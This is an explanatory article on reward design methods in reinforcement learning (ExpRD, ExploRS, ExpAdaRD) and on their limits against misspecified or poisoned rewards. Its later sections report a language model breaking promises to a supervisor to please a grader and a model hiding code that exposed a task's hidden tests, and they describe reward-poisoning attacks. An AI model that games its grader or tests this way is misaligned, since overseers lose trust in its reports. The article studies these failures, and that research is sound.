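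With a budget of five, ExpRD put a high positive reward on picking up the key at the key's location. An engineer would probably have put a bonus there too. This bonus avoids the loop that ruined the hand-made reward because the learner can collect it only once. After the learner picks up the key, no action returns it to a state without the key.

Devidze and colleagues also tested a learner that used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. It received its exact position on the line instead of a grid cell, and trained with REINFORCE, which directly adjusts each action's probability according to the rewards that follow it. Episodes could last 150 steps instead of 50, and the results are averages over 20 runs. All four designed rewards again sped up learning substantially, though slightly less than for the Q-learners. The network, like the Q-learners, failed to learn from the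 original reward.

Devidze warns that invariance "might not hold anymore" for this learner. The proofs concern policies that can pick the best action in every state independently. A network uses the same weights for all positions, so an adjustment at one point on the line also changes what it does elsewhere. If it can't represent an optimal policy exactly, it can only learn an approximation, and two rewards with the same optimal policies can lead to different approximations. The curves show that the network performed much better on the original task with the designed rewards than without them. They don't show that it ended with the policy it would have reached by training on the original reward for long enough.

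## What the method can and cannot do about wrongly specified rewards

The 2021 paper describes reward bugs as a risk of shaping rewards by hand. In the thesis, Devidze warns more broadly that, without invariance, an agent may exploit flaws in its reward function and behave in ways nobody intended, which researchers often call "reward hacking".

ExpRD could help prevent wrongly specified rewards. A designer writes a simple reward for reaching the goal, and a teacher who knows the best behaviour turns that reward into one that teaches quickly, so nobody needs to add risky bonuses by hand. The learner trains on this one reward throughout, and it has so few entries that a person can check it for mistakes or tampering. This argument fails if the original reward is wrong, if nobody knows the best behaviour, if the learner's needs change during training, or if a short reward function is no easier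 to check than a long one.

### The original reward may be wrong

ExpRD keeps the designed reward faithful to the original one, including any mistake in it. The teacher takes the target policy and all the optimality gaps from the original reward, so the calculation uses no separate information about what people actually want.

Devidze illustrates the need for invariance with the textbook robot that makes new garbage to collect. Whether invariance would help depends on whether the reward for collecting garbage is part of the original reward. Suppose the original reward is for a clean room, and someone adds a bonus for each item collected to speed up learning. The bonus is a reward bug, and ExpRD would rule it out. But if the original reward is given per item collected, and littering yields more reward than cleaning, then littering is the optimal policy. The teacher would make it the target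 policy, and ExpRD would look for the few rewards that teach it best.

A goal is easier to state correctly than a long list of bonuses, and ExpRD removes the reason for writing the list. But a goal alone leaves out whatever the agent must avoid on the way. A robot rewarded only for reaching the exit has no reason to walk around a vase. Devidze suggests letting teachers state rules in temporal logic, for example that a robot must charge its battery before going to the goal. That would make it easier to write a more complete goal, but someone would still have to think of each rule.

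Another reply is that people can check the policy and the reward before training. The teacher has the optimal policy and can watch it run, and a positive reward for tipping a bin onto the floor would be hard to miss. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) tested a related idea on reward functions that a program infers from ranked examples of behaviour. In one of its examples, a car learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The program may infer a reward in which only a person with a dog matters, and the car may then fail to stop for a dog on its own. The program therefore shows how much each feature affects the reward, so a tester who sees a low weight on "dog" can reject the reward before the car encounters a dog on its own.

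Correcting the reward through feedback on explanations worked well in most of the five small test tasks, but the type of explanation mattered. In a task with lava that never appeared in the training data, the average score was −7.72 with the uncorrected reward. Feedback on explanations that showed the direction of each feature's effect raised it to −2.50, the best possible score. Saliency maps show how strongly a feature matters but not whether it counts for or against. In the dog task, the average score with feedback on these maps was −15.6, far worse than the −4.19 without any explanations. A person can therefore approve an explanation of a reward and still get the wrong behaviour.

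Language models now provide evidence of what happens when the original reward is wrongly specified. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning against a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each model then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

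The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So during training, the model became much more responsive to what it had learned about the grader.

The grader's score here is the original reward, with no shaping bonus added. If that score rewards a broken promise, every redesign that satisfies invariance will still reward it. The same is true of cheating on tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent group that tests AI models. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.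 The tests were meant to check for working software, but a model can pass them without producing any.

Correcting the grader might not be enough either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model optimizing for the grader's approval and one optimizing for what its developers intend behave the same unless the grader is absent or makes mistakes. ExpRD's guarantee covers which policies are optimal in the training task, but not which goals a learner acquires or how it will act elsewhere.

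### Why train a learner when the solution is known?

ExpRD's teacher has to solve the task first, so a learner that is a program could usually just carry out the solution. The paper's main answer to this objection is that the learner may be human.

A teacher's solution may also be incomplete but still useful. In the test with the key, for example, rewards from a rough version of the task were enough to teach a neural network. In their 2024 paper on adaptive rewards, Devidze and colleagues note that even a fairly weak target policy can serve, provided that the actions it values most are nearly optimal. One such policy goes right everywhere in the corridor except in cell 1, where it turns back. It never gets out of cell 1, but its action value there is higher for "right" than for turning back. The proof of invariance, however, requires an optimal target policy, so it does not cover weaker ones.

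In many tasks nobody has even a weak solution, and these are also tasks in which designers can easily misjudge a reward. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla developed ExploRS for such cases and presented it at NeurIPS in 2022. There is no teacher, and the agent designs its own rewards as it learns. It trains on the sum of three terms:

R_new(s, a) = R(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s)

R is the original reward, R_φ is a reward function that the agent learns, and B is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. If n(s) counts the visits so far to a state, or to a group of similar states, the bonus is

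B(s) = λ / √( (λ / B_max)² + n(s) )

It starts at B_max and shrinks with every visit. If λ and B_max are both 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5 after three visits and to 0.1 after 99.

The agent updates the learned part, R_φ, from its own experience:

1. It runs its current policy and records each step.
2. For each step, it compares the original reward it went on to collect with what it usually collects from that state.
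3. It raises R_φ for actions that did better than usual, relative to the other actions in that state, and lowers it for actions that did worse.
4. It continues training its policy on the new sum.

Earlier methods also learned a reward this way, but they had nothing to learn from until the agent first received an original reward. The bonus leads the agent to that first reward.

Devidze proves how the two parts work together for a simplified learner on a chain of cells. The agent starts with n₁ cells to its right and n₂ to its left. It earns a reward only by leaving at the right end, and the episode finishes without a reward if it leaves at the left. The last column of the table applies the formulas to n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

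| Added rewards | Steps needed to learn the optimal policy | With n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned part only | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Bonus only | n₁ · (n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The exponential figures depend on the simplified learner as well as the chain. An agent that picked left or right at random at every step would first reach the goal after 1,302 steps on average. The theorem still shows that the two parts complement each other, but it makes the task look harder than it is for an ordinary learner.

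The experiments used a chain of this size, the four rooms, and a version of the key task with ten keys, only one of which fits. Some versions added a distracting reward of 0.01 for doing the wrong thing. In every experiment, ExploRS beat the original reward, each of its own parts used alone, and adapted versions of two earlier methods. In the key task with distractions, the three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus did worse than the original reward alone. Devidze attributes this to their reinforcing the policy that collected the small reward. An agent that designs its own rewards can therefore make a minor flaw in the original reward more harmful.

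ExploRS also gives up invariance, a property that Devidze links to reward hacking. The thesis lists self-supervised reward design, the family that includes ExploRS, as lacking it. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) raises the same objection to curiosity bonuses in general, which can change the optimal policy just as careless shaping can. In ExploRS the bonus fades as the agent revisits states, which limits the damage. The learned part of the reward does not have to fade, and it is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

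### Adapting the reward to the learner

ExpRD produces a single reward function for all learners and all stages of training. A learner that tends to turn back at the first room's doorway may badly need a reward there, but the same reward adds little for one that already finds its way out. ExpAdaRD, the group's 2024 method, adapts the reward during training.

Devidze and colleagues state this as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The learner updates its policy π to improve its return under the reward R, and the teacher picks the R that makes the updated policy as good as possible:

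maximise J(π_new) over R, where π_new = L(π, R)

L is the learner's update rule. J measures how good the new policy's actions are by the target policy's standards, in the states that the target policy visits. Solving this directly would mean running the learner's update for every candidate reward. Devidze and colleagues instead work out what happens in a single small update of a simple learner, and derive a score that needs only the learner's current policy. In the version they use, the score is

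I(R) = Σ_s μ_T(s) · μ_L(s) · Σ_a π(a | s)² · [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] · [R(s, a) − R̄(s)]

Here μ_T(s) and μ_L(s) are how often the target policy and the learner visit state s, and π(a | s) is the learner's probability of choosing action a in s. A(s, a) is the action's advantage, its value minus the value of following the target policy. If the target policy is optimal, this is the negative of the optimality gap. Ā and R̄ are the averages of A and R over the learner's current choices. A reward function therefore scores well if it gives more than the average reward to better-than-average actions, in states that both the learner and the target policy visit.

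In cell 2 of the corridor, "left" has an advantage of −1.539. A reward of 1 for going right there adds 0.192 to the score, before the weighting for visits, if the learner chooses evenly between the two moves. It adds only 0.025 if the learner already goes right nine times in ten, so the teacher has reason to focus elsewhere.

The contribution is also 0.025 for a learner that goes *left* nine times in ten, although that learner needs far more help. The score measures how much the next update can improve the policy, and one small update barely changes a policy that strongly favours one action. A teacher that can reward only a few states may therefore choose those where the learner is undecided over those where it strongly favours the wrong action.

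Devidze and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the learner reaches the right policy after a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. The proof drops the invariance and readability requirements and assumes a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This learner would need only one round with potential-based shaping built on the optimal values. The theorem therefore shows that the adaptive score works, but not that adapting is better than a good fixed reward.

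The experiments support adapting the reward. In the four rooms, with one set of rewards per region, Devidze and colleagues compared ExpAdaRD with the original reward, with ExpRD's fixed score, and with a reward that satisfied invariance but maximised no score. They tested a learner that started at random and five learners with different bad habits at the doorways. Learning was substantially faster with ExpAdaRD in both cases, and its lead was larger with the five varied learners. ExpAdaRD also did better than the alternatives in the key task.

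Adapting the reward during training makes it harder to check. In the four-room environment, the teacher redesigned the reward every five episodes, which comes to 40,000 reward functions over 200,000 episodes. Redesigning it every 100 episodes worked about as well and made the results less variable, but a person checking the rewards would still have 2,000 to read. Devidze and colleagues also warn that changing the reward could make learning unstable, and they have no theory of when this happens.

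### Checking for tampering

ExpRD grew out of research on reward poisoning. Three of its four authors had worked on such attacks, first in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) and then in a longer study, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020). In the longer study, the attacker knows the task's rewards and transitions and looks for the smallest change that makes a chosen policy better than every other by a set margin. Rakhsha and colleagues observe that this is mathematically the same as teaching, with an adversary as the teacher. They found that the attacker can easily succeed under mild conditions.

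Like an attack that alters rewards, ExpRD requires a target policy to outperform other policies, but it looks for the most informative reward in a few states instead of the smallest change to the reward. It also restricts the target to policies that are optimal under the original reward. Only this restriction distinguishes a helpful teacher from an attacker, so the method offers no protection if someone has already altered the original reward.

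Sparse rewards should help against some poisoning attacks, though the 2021 paper doesn't test this. With a budget of five in the 49-cell grid, 43 cells must have no reward, so a nonzero value in any of them is a sign of tampering. Small changes spread across the whole table would therefore be obvious, whereas they would be hard to notice in a dense reward.

When the error is in the size of an existing reward, the positions of the non-zero entries don't reveal it. In the corridor, a bonus of 1 for going right in cell 2 is harmless, but a bonus of 5 in the same place keeps the learner from ever leaving. To tell which bonus is harmful, a person has to calculate the best policy under each. A computer can do this for a small task whether the reward is sparse or dense, so sparseness matters mainly when someone checks the reward by eye.

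Rakhsha and colleagues also study attackers who alter the feedback while the agent is learning. This leaves the written reward function intact, so a defender could not detect the attack by reading it and would have to compare the rewards the agent receives with those the function specifies.

### Self-designed rewards for language models

Devidze proposes extending self-designed rewards to language models, so that an agent built on one would keep refining its own reward signals instead of relying on a fixed reward function. But language models can produce plausible, false information, so self-generated rewards would need a guarantee of invariance to be reliable. Researchers also still need a rigorous way to judge the quality of these rewards.

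ExploRS can't provide the guarantee, and even with it, the rewards would be faithful only to the original reward. For a language model, that original reward is often the score of a fallible grader.

The same problem arises when language models write rewards for other agents. The rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) carry no guarantee of invariance. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't be collected repeatedly, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. Bonuses at every step are riskier because an agent may delay finishing to collect more of them.

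In robotics, *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses a form of potential-based shaping, not ExpRD, to ensure that a reward learned from demonstrations preserves the optimal policy and so prevent reward hacking. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the ExploRS paper. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test ExpRD, ExpAdaRD or ExploRS on a language model.
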